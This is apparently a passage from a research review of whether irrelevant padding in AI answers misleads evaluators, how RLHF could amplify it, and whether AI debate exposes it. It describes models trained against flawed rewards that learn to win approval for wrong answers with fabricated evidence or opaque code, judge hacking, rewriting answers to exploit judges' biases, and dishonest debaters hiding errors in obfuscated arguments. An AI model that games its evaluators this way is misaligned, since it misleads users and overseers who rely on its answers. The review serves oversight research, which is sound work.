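The researchers also tested people afterwards without AI help. They argue that incorrect explanations impair learning, but the evidence is mixed. Average scores on the later test were 63.3% after incorrect explanations, 65.4% after answers alone and 72.5% after correct explanations, and the first score did not differ significantly from either of the others. When participants had to describe the styles in their own words, however, those who had read incorrect explanations did significantly worse than those who had seen only the answers.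 Because the AI model's answer was always correct, the study did not test whether an explanation can make people accept a wrong answer.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving out something relevant, which is close to the reverse of padding. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts judged whether they would trust an AI system that based its decisions partly on race and gender. Those who saw explanations that didn't mention race or gender tended to trust the system, which people otherwise found untrustworthy.

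### Explanations with no useful content

Some researchers have tested "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information, an idea that goes back to Langer and colleagues' copying-machine study. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shymanski and colleagues (2025) in which users found placebic explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on. Irrelevant material may affect satisfaction more than belief, though, as the neuroscience research suggested. Lukassen and colleagues also ran their own placebic test, using language models in place of human readers, and concluded that the presence of text, whatever its content, raised confidence in a forecasting task.

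Experiments on people's trust are less worrying. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared meaningful explanations of an AI classifier's decisions with random ones. Neither kind raised people's self-reported trust. Adding an explanation lowered that trust when the classifier was right 97% of the time, and made no difference when it was right only 3% of the time, because people distrusted it anyway. People who saw random explanations showed the most mistrust in their behaviour when the classifier had middling accuracy.

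People could probably see that the random explanations made no sense, and may have judged the classifier more harshly for it, as the neuroscience experts did with irrelevant brain science. Plausible padding is harder to recognise as useless.

Another null result comes from a study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025). In two user studies, neither the type of explanation nor whether people got one at all affected whether they trusted the system when they should. Hybrid explanations raised reported trust in the first study but not in the second. Explanations evidently don't increase trust in every setting, and people who already have a strong opinion of a system may largely ignore its explanations.

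Steyvers and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues (2023) in which people considered longer peer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive and informative even when the information in them was the same. This is probably the best evidence that padding by repetition can raise ratings of an evaluative text. However, the people were judging reviews, which can be more or less useful without being right or wrong.

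People can misjudge AI answers even when they compare two side by side. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people saw pairs of responses to the same query, one of higher quality than the other, from systems that look up documents before answering. The response they judged trustworthy was not always the better one. The experiment tested how explanations affect trust, so it doesn't show whether irrelevant detail caused the misjudgments.

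There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that adds verified irrelevant sentences to both right and wrong AI answers, assigns the versions to people at random, and counts how many wrong answers they accept. It would be fairly easy to run. Some people would see the original answers, and others would see them with about 100 extra words of neutral facts, irrelevant technical language or relevant working. Including relevant working would separate the effect of irrelevance from that of length.

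An experiment to test whether padding makes people accept more wrong answers would need to be large. Suppose people accept 10% of wrong answers without padding. If padding raised that to 13%, as the most recent estimate of the seductive details effect would suggest, the experiment would need about 1,800 judgments of wrong answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a rise to 16%, as the larger estimate of seductive allure implies, would take only about 490 per condition. Kim and colleagues had 308 judgments for each type of answer, so even a well-designed study of that size could miss the effect.

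### What each experiment varies

The experiments changed different things, and most changed length and relevance together. "Not separated" means a model wrote the text freely, so the text could contain both relevant reasons and padding.

| Study | Length | Relevance | Truth | Style | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Varied | Not separated | Right and wrong answers | Stated confidence varied | Longer explanations raise confidence without improving discrimination |
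| Kim and colleagues | Changed when an explanation was added | Not separated | Right and wrong answers | Kept similar | Explanations raise agreement with both right and wrong answers |
| Marusich and colleagues | Similar across explanations | Not separated | Right and wrong predictions | Varied | Explanations can raise reliance without raising accuracy, and persuasive wording adds little |
| Lane and colleagues | Changed when an explanation was added | Not separated | Good and bad recommendations | Not varied | Explanations can make evaluators less likely to overrule bad advice |
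| Danry and colleagues | Similar for honest and deceptive explanations | Irrelevant explanations removed, but logical validity varied | Varied | Similar reading level | False reasons can strengthen belief in a wrong label, at least for news |
| Spitzer and colleagues | At most three sentences | All explanations mentioned visible features | Explanations varied, answers always right | Kept similar | False reasons make right answers less useful than true reasons do |
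| *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* | Changed when an explanation was added | Meaningful or random | Classifier accuracy varied | Not varied | Explanations without useful content don't automatically raise trust |

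## Whether training teaches models to pad

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A developer who trains a model on judgments like these rewards whatever raised the ratings. Even a slight preference for padding among raters could therefore lead the model to pad its explanations regularly.

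### How a small preference grows

Suppose raters compare two answers of equal quality, one of them padded, and choose the padded one 60% of the time. Developers usually fit the reward model to such choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

For this to equal 60%, the reward model must give padding a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.405.

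The developers then train the model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If p_ref(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, the best trade-off is

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the bonus multiplies the odds of padding by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. A model that padded 10% of its answers started with odds of 1 to 9. After training the odds are about 6.4 to 1, so it pads 86.5% of its answers, although the raters chose padding only 60% of the time.

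The table shows how often the model pads after training, again starting from 10%.

| How often raters choose the padded answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 10.7% | 11.5% | 19.8% |
| 55% | 12.0% | 14.2% | 45.3% |
| 60% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 86.5% |

These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, that the reward model learns the raters' preference exactly, and that padding earns the same bonus on every question. They also assume that padded and unpadded answers don't differ in any other way that affects the reward. A developer who stops training early will get less padding than the table shows. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

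Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Their subject is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem applies to any behaviour that can be scored. For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the change in its rate is

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the original rate, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among answers with and without the behaviour, and Z is the average over all answers. In the padding example m₁ is 57.7, m₀ is 1 and Z is 6.67, so the change is 0.09 × 56.7 / 6.67, or 76.5 percentage points.

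The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost never pads, so training has little padding to amplify. Because of the exponentials, if training pushes hard enough for reward, a few padded answers with very high rewards can outweigh many with low ones. Padding may therefore increase even under a reward model that scores padding slightly lower on average.

Instead of this training, developers can generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that this also amplifies behaviours that raise the reward. Suppose ten answers are equally good, each has a 10% chance of being padded, and padding raises the reward. At least one will be padded 65% of the time, and the developer will then keep a padded one.

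Models can learn to pad even if raters care much more about correctness. If raters choose a right answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, correctness earns a bonus of ln(9) = 2.2, more than five times the bonus for padding. Training then favors correctness much more strongly than padding, but a padded right answer still scores higher than a plain one. On questions the model can't answer correctly, it can earn only the padding bonus.

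The dilution experiments suggest that the bonus might also depend on whether the answer is right. If raters chose the padded version of a wrong answer 60% of the time but had no preference between versions of a right one, the optimal model would pad 86.5% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. To approach these rates, a model would need some internal information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

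Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward with the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing. In the simple padding example, subtracting 0.405 from the reward for every padded answer would keep the padding rate at 10%. Applying the penalty is difficult because a word count can't identify padding.

### What would show that padding misleads

The calculation shows how padding could spread, but a model that pads more after training isn't necessarily misleading anyone. Four findings together would make a strong case:

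- The model pads more as training proceeds.
- It pads wrong answers more than right answers to equally difficult questions.
- Evaluators approve more wrong answers when the padding is present.
- The extra approval disappears when researchers delete the padding and leave the rest of the answer alone.

A model that padded every answer out of habit could still mislead people, but comparing its wrong and right answers wouldn't show more padding in the wrong ones. Training may also teach a model to argue better and pad more at the same time, and either change would raise approval. Deleting the padding helps show how much of the increase it caused. Even all four findings together wouldn't show that the model intended to mislead.

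### Training that raised approval without accuracy

Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment is the best-known attempt to show that ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing. In the question-answering task, each passage was about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and came with a question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong answer. Three to five people had established the correct answer without a time limit. In the programming task, the model's solution to a problem counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

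Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's evaluations of answers and supporting arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

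The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small even by 2024 standards. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers to questions and 10 students to judge the programs. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
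|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The false positive rates cover only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed doesn't explain the increase.

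If correctness stayed exactly the same, nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The share of all answers that are both wrong and approved equals (approval − correctness + error rate) / 2. On that assumption, it rose by 10.8, 8.4 and 14.4 percentage points in the three rows. The share that was both right and approved fell by 4.8 points in the first row, rose by 1.0 in the second and hardly moved in the third.

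Lower effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the result. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more errors after training. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, the model's wrong answers misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

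Wen and colleagues did not describe padding as one of the trained model's tactics. When answering questions, the model supported wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence, argued consistently for one side, and made subtler errors about cause and effect. Before this training, it sometimes invented nonsensical or irrelevant evidence, and sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Evaluators noticed these faults. Training seems to have removed this irrelevant material, presumably because it weakened the arguments.

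Some of the false evidence that persuaded evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study may also have been irrelevant. In one example, the question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, and the model wrongly answered that publishers would gain funds. It quoted figures on how much open access would add to national economies, including $16 billion a year for the United States. One evaluator was persuaded and mentioned the statistics. Wen and colleagues class this as fabricated evidence, but even genuine figures about the American economy would be weak evidence about publishers' income. A single example isn't enough to tell how often this happened.

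In programming, the trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow it relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. Hard-to-read code and narrow testing misled these evaluators, and the code may not have contained anything irrelevant.

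### The 2026 re-examination

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the code behind these results. The training program cut each story to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story.

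Under these conditions the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so a plausible argument was almost the only thing that could earn reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In another run, they kept the newer model but cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the original decline also depended on other details of the setup.

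Wen and colleagues replied that people often can't read a long source either, so a reward model without the story is a realistic stand-in for a hurried rater. This argument has some merit, but their human evaluators did have the passage, and the paper hadn't mentioned the cuts to the reward model's input. The result is better evidence about training against a judge who can't check answers than about RLHF in general.

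The re-examination has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. Higher accuracy doesn't show that the remaining wrong answers were less convincing. If the false positive rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2% while wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved would have fallen only from 24% to 20%. Users would be better off overall, but each wrong answer would be harder to catch.

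The code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. If so, part of the result came from a restriction that works against padding, since it leaves little room for anything unnecessary.

### Reward models and automated judges in 2026

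Whether training rewards padding depends on who or what rates the answers. Earlier automated judges often favoured longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Chiang and Lee (2024) that used questions that needed no calculation because the answer was already in the text. Models trained with RLHF often calculated anyway and sometimes introduced errors. GPT-4, used as a judge, tended to choose the long answer even when it was wrong and the short one was right.

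More recent results differ in direction as well as size. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). A model without a length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases.

An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer far more often when that answer was verbose, but did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and more often chose a concise wrong answer over a verbose right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by removing the part of the models' internal activity that distinguished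 long answers from short ones.

This is good evidence that a preference for length is not inevitable, but it doesn't quite test padding. A language model lengthened the correct answers, and the extra words may have included useful working. The researchers also didn't lengthen the wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether padding makes errors harder to notice.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested automated judges on 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The last column applies the padding calculation to these scores, counting each tie as half a vote for each answer and using β = 0.1 and a starting rate of 10%.

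| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer | Padding after training, if this judge supplied the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.0% |

The last column is an illustration, since nobody trained a model on these ratings. It shows that the choice of judge could determine whether padding dominates or almost disappears. The two negative scores are uncertain. On 50 pairs, −0.12 means Claude chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one. All five judges are also much less capable than current models.

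A preference for length didn't mean the judges ignored content. When Soumik cut an answer short, all five chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Formatting often mattered more than length. Four of the judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 of those pairs, two people chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average.

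*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) came closer to testing pure padding by adding the same generic, harmless text to answers. The bias score was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models, which resisted the filler much better but not completely. A stock passage is probably easier to dismiss than padding a model has written to suit the question.

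Asking the same judge several times didn't help much, because its errors were so similar each time. The smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority vote of five. Yang and colleagues measured this on ordinary comparisons without the filler, but adding more raters who all share a bias has the same problem.

### Answers that look informative

Length may be a stand-in for something that judges value more. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied automated judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. The paper defined the more informative answer as the one that added more explanations, facts, context or examples beyond a minimal reply. GPT-4o made this assessment without seeing the image.

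In one example, the question was about a park's name, which wasn't visible. One answer was, correctly, that the name wasn't visible. The other gave a name, with the claim that it was written on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when given the question directly, answered that the name couldn't be determined.

The researchers measured the bias as the gap between a judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer and its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. On one benchmark the gap was 59.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Making the answers equally long reduced the gaps to 44.6 and 33.7. Length therefore explained only part of the bias, and a developer who penalised long answers would leave most of it in place.

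Informativeness and irrelevance are different. The invented park name was false but directly relevant. The definition of informativeness would also cover a sentence about wage rigidity in the salary example, however, so a judge that gives credit for facts and context without checking their relevance to the question would probably reward padding too.

Zou and colleagues had the judge first correct both answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected version. This lowered the bias by up to 17% and raised performance by up to 9.8%. The method might do less against padding, because true but irrelevant sentences would pass a fact check.

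*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searched for such weaknesses automatically. It had one language model rewrite wrong answers to appeal to a judge's possible biases, such as a preference for novel information, while trying to keep the outcome the same. Across seven judges, the average error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points, and by 11.1 points in maths. The researchers report that neither added length nor changed answers explained the effect.

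The size of that increase is hard to interpret. Lai and colleagues kept a bias only if it raised the judge's error rate on a test set, then reported the average increase on that same set for the biases they kept. This makes an increase almost certain and exaggerates its size. The method is still useful for finding wordings that make a wrong answer more appealing, and a model trained against the judge could find them too.

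### Judge hacking without padding

Researchers can also train a model against an automated judge and read what it produces. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) reports such a study. Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors rather than by being right. Two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were trained on school maths problems and rewarded according to the probability the judge assigned to the final answer being correct. The judge saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer.

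Wang recorded approval in 11 combinations of model and judge, and it rose in all of them. Accuracy did not clearly improve in any of the 12 combinations tested. One 3-billion-parameter judge's approval of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A 1-billion-parameter judge ended up accepting nearly every answer when only 2% were right.

Padding does not seem to have caused this. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than the ones it rejected. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, those that fooled it averaged 124 tokens and those it rejected averaged 146. In the remaining combination, the lengths were about the same.

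Wang also classified the first error in 220 accepted answers. The model had set the problem up wrongly in 127, made an arithmetic slip in 54, and misread a quantity in 28. One solution correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The solution was fluent and every sentence in it was relevant, but the judge missed the wrong sum at the end.

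The study shows that judge hacking doesn't require padding, but its design left little room for padding. The models could write at most 256 tokens per answer, and they had first learned from short worked solutions. Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that training can't amplify a behaviour that the original model almost never shows. A larger model writing essays or medical advice would have more room to pad and more examples of padding in its earlier training.

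When Wang rewarded actual correctness as a control, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller model again showed no clear improvement. The smaller model's lack of progress therefore can't be attributed entirely to the judge.

### How much chatbots pad, and when

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov and colleagues introduce YapBench, a benchmark that measures unnecessary text more directly than a word count does. Its 304 prompts need only a very short reply, such as "Who wrote 1984?", a request for a one-line command, or a message with no clear meaning. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply that was still correct and clear, then counted how many extra characters a chatbot used.

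Among 76 models available by about the end of 2025, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most concise, with a typical excess of 23 characters. GPT-5.2 still ranked ninth with an excess of 87. When asked to name the largest planet, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter", while several newer models added its diameter and other facts. These additions are padding in the strict sense because they are true but don't affect whether "Jupiter" is correct.

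Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models. That accounts for about 4% of the variation and could easily arise by chance. Borisov and colleagues think that preference training contributes, which is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model before and after training. Some models were very brief in one category and wordy in another, so developers can evidently control wordiness.

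An experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2023), described by Wen and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that training can lengthen answers. A model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes began to write lengthy replies of lower quality. This fits the Bradley-Terry calculation, although the replies could contain errors and repetition as well as padding.

YapBench can't show whether padding hides errors, because its questions are so easy that almost any chatbot should answer them correctly. Work by Zhang and colleagues is more relevant. It examines "verbosity compensation", in which a model uses more words than it needs even when told to be concise. According to Borisov and colleagues, GPT-4 did this in about half of its answers on some tasks. Verbose answers were often less accurate, and models tended to be wordier when other measures suggested that they were uncertain.

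This is the best evidence that unnecessary text concentrates on wrong answers. It doesn't show that training caused the pattern or that the text misled anyone. Researchers could control for difficulty by having a model answer each question several times and comparing its right and wrong answers to the same question.

If models reliably pad wrong answers more often than right ones, an informed evaluator could use padding as evidence. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and pads 30% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Padding then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so it halves the odds that an answer is right from 4:1 to 2:1, which lowers the probability from 80% to 67%. An evaluator who takes padding as a sign of expertise wrongly raises her estimate.

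Reward models may make this worse by discouraging models from saying they are unsure, which is a more useful sign of doubt. All five reward models in Fein and colleagues' study scored a direct wrong answer above the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer included the hedge, their accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. A model trained on such rewards would learn to leave out its doubts, but those rewards would not discourage it from adding background facts when it was uncertain. It is not known whether models replace stated doubts with background facts.

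### How the studies compare with the test

None of these studies reports all four findings. In several experiments, researchers supplied both versions of an answer, which gives the same comparison as deleting text that a model had added.

| Study | More padding with training | More padding in wrong answers | Higher approval of wrong answers | Effect disappears without the padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
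| Wen and colleagues | Padding not measured | Not measured | Yes, mainly through other tactics | Not tested |
| Chandna and colleagues | Padding not measured | Not measured | No human evaluators | Not tested |
| Fein and colleagues | Reward models only | Only right answers lengthened | Not tested | Length raised or lowered scores, depending on the model |
| Soumik | Judges only | Pairs of equal quality | Not tested separately | Three judges favoured the longer version, two did not |
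| Yang and colleagues | Judges only | Not tested | Not reported separately | Adding filler changed verdicts, less so for strong judges |
| Zou and colleagues | Judges only | Not tested | Yes, when they looked more informative | Most of the bias remained at equal length |
| Lai and colleagues | Judges only | Only wrong answers rewritten | Yes, from automated judges | Rewriting changed more than padding |
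| Wang | No sign of it | Not measured, but accepted wrong answers were mostly shorter than rejected ones | Yes, without extra length | Not tested |
| Borisov and colleagues | Weak trend across models | Questions too easy to tell | Not measured | Not tested |

The largest gap in the research is the lack of experiments that delete irrelevant detail from text models learned to write during training. Researchers could save a model at several stages of training, collect its right and wrong answers to the same questions, and have people mark the irrelevant sentences. Other evaluators would then judge each answer with or without those sentences. A third version, with some relevant sentences removed instead, would show whether shortening alone changed their judgments.

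The human study need not be very large if the effect is large. For example, deleting the padding might lower the false positive rate from 65% to 53%, which would undo half of the rise that Wen and colleagues measured with their task-specific reward model. About 260 judgments of wrong answers for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

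## Whether debate exposes irrelevant detail

A person rating one model's answer has to notice any irrelevant detail without help. Debate adds a second model with an incentive to point it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge directly. In their proposal, the model that convinces the judge gets the reward.

In the salary example, an opponent could answer the neutral-facts version by writing, "Only the first sentence bears on the question, and it is wrong because the rise applies to $40,000." For a reply like this to protect the judge from padding, four premises have to hold:

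- The opponent can identify the irrelevant material.
- Objecting to the material costs less than producing it.
- The judge understands the objection.
- Material that the judge has discounted stops influencing her.

None of the debate experiments described below varied how much irrelevant content the debaters used, so the evidence on each premise is indirect.

### Identifying the padding and objecting to it

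An opponent can test a sentence by deleting it and checking whether the answer loses any support. Deleting the payslip sentence clearly removes no support. The sentence "Applying the rise first and the cut second would lead to the same final salary" is harder to dismiss because it seems relevant.

Researchers have focused more on how well critics find errors than on how well they find irrelevant detail. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also reported problems that didn't exist.

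Picking out what matters is hard even for people. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), skilled human debaters argued about a story that the judge couldn't see. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater could have made better use of the story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the most common cause of a wrong verdict was the honest side's poor choice of quotations, and often the story contained a passage that would have settled the question. A debater who misses the decisive passage in a story could also miss the decisive sentence in a padded answer.

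The opponent doesn't have to mention the padding, though. Showing that the salary ends at $48,000 may be enough, because irrelevant facts should do little to weaken proof. Debate may therefore protect judges from padding mainly by directing them to the error. Objecting to irrelevant detail matters more when no single fact is conclusive.

A short objection can often answer a lot of irrelevant detail. The sample objection has 18 words and deals with 32 words of neutral facts, and it would deal with 300 words just as well. But the sentence about the order of the changes needs its own reply, such as "Swapping the order doesn't change the final figure, but that figure is $48,000." That reply has 13 words, almost as many as the 15-word sentence it answers. In a turn of 100 words, the opponent could fit the general objection and six replies of this length, but would have to leave a seventh such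 point unanswered.

The debater with the weaker case has an incentive to add irrelevant detail. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey suggest that a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose to make the outcome less predictable, as people do when they are losing at Go. Suppose a debater would win 10% of the time on the merits, but raising side issues makes the judge guess in half of the debates. The debater then wins 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30% of the time. The same confusion would lower the stronger side's chances from 90% to 70%, so a debater with a good case has a reason to keep things simple. A judge who knew this could treat needless complication as a sign of a weak case, but she would sometimes penalise an honest debater whose subject is complicated.

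### Whether the judge follows the objection

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, read 24 debates in which their strongest automated judge had made a mistake. Twelve were about logic puzzles. In 11 of those, the judge's own faulty logic caused the mistake, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

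Human judges sometimes miss good objections. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the debates they got wrong. This figure covers only debates with mistaken verdicts, so it doesn't show how often judges miss objections in general.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, separated the ability to find a flaw from the ability to convince a judge of it. They trained a critic on maths solutions whose correctness they knew. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading an automated judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.

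An objection that a detail is irrelevant could be easier to follow than an objection to a mathematical step. Most people can see that payslips have nothing to do with percentages. But a judge who has never heard of wage rigidity has only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on. A dishonest debater can also dismiss relevant material, such as "The cut brought the salary down to $40,000", as a distraction. If dishonest debaters make this accusation as often as honest ones, the judge learns nothing from the accusation itself and has to work out whether it is true.

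### Whether discounted material loses its influence

Irrelevant detail may still affect a judge's decision after she accepts the objection to it. Meyvis and Janiszewski found that irrelevant product information kept weakening people's beliefs even after they acknowledged it was irrelevant.

The averaging model shows how much influence the objection has to remove. In the earlier calculation, the wrong claim alone brought the evaluator down to 20%, but four neutral sentences at 75% each brought her back up to 64%. If an objection reduces the weight of each neutral sentence from 1 to w, her estimate becomes

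J = (0.20 + 4w × 0.75) / (1 + 4w)

In this model, if she half accepts an objection and so halves the weight, her estimate is 57% and she still approves the wrong answer. Her estimate falls below 50% only if w is below 0.3.

The timing of a warning could also matter. Igou and Bless removed the dilution effect by warning people before they read the irrelevant information, but an opponent in a debate normally replies after the judge has read it. If early warnings work better, a developer could show the judge the criticism before the answer, though this might bias her against a good answer.

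The best evidence in debate's favour is a 2004 experiment, published in Chinese, on how people's aims affect dilution. It compared six groups. One considered the opposite conclusion, and the others expected to explain their judgments, tried to be unbiased, thought about their values, thought about the impression they would make, or had no particular aim. Only considering the opposite removed the dilution effect. The researchers suggested that the opposite conclusion gives people a second reference point for correcting their first judgment.

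A debate makes every judge consider the opposite, because one of the models is arguing for it. The experiment's result also fits Tetlock and Boettger's finding that accountability makes dilution worse, and it suggests that telling judges to be fair won't help. However, people in the experiment produced the opposite case themselves, while a debate judge reads someone else's. The dilution effect is also a gap between people who see irrelevant facts and people who don't. Considering the opposite could close this gap by making the second group more moderate, which wouldn't help anyone catch an error.

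An earlier experiment in the same work tested how different kinds of irrelevant information affected the judgments of 78 people. It weakened their judgments unless it was both untypical of the category and of a kind that people seldom find informative. An opponent who objects to the oddest sentences in an answer may therefore be objecting to the least harmful ones.

### Side issues and obfuscated arguments

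Debate researchers have given more attention to a different problem, which Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. They tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find.

Padding surrounds an argument, so an opponent can ask the judge to ignore it and look at what remains. In an obfuscated argument, the conclusion may depend on every step. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that every step is right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. An honest opponent can say that the argument probably contains an error, but can't say where. A judge who checks one step at random has only a small chance of finding an error. If she rejects the argument because of its length, she will also have to reject long arguments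 that are sound.

In the salary example, anyone who finds the sentence containing "cancels" has found the error. Padding may delay the search, but it doesn't make the error harder to recognise. A debater could also combine the two methods by hiding a weak argument among side issues, and an opponent would have to remove the side issues before addressing the argument.

Barnes and Christiano also found that debaters could win with ambiguous language, by giving a word one meaning at first and another when challenged. Their remedy was cross-examination. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains, for a related use, that developers can save a snapshot of a model's state and question a copy from that point. The copy hasn't seen the later challenge, so it can't adapt its answer to it. Human debaters can't be reset like this, and UK AISI notes that more recent experiments with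 people have left out cross-examination.

Cross-examination could probably help against padding too, although nobody seems to have tried it. The opponent could ask a copy of the debater whether its answer would still hold without the sentences about payslips. If the copy answers yes, the judge can ignore those sentences; otherwise, the debater has to defend a nonexistent connection between them and its answer.

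Obfuscated arguments need a different remedy, because the dishonest debater's copy may not know where the error is either. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes a protocol in which one model breaks a claim into smaller ones and another estimates how likely each is to be true. The second model can then express doubt without locating the error. The protocol's guarantees depend on stability, meaning that small changes in these estimates don't greatly change the result. Guan and Hou built the first complete version with trained language models. Their paper, *When Debate Fails*, reports misaligned incentives even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

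### Debate and consultancy with human judges

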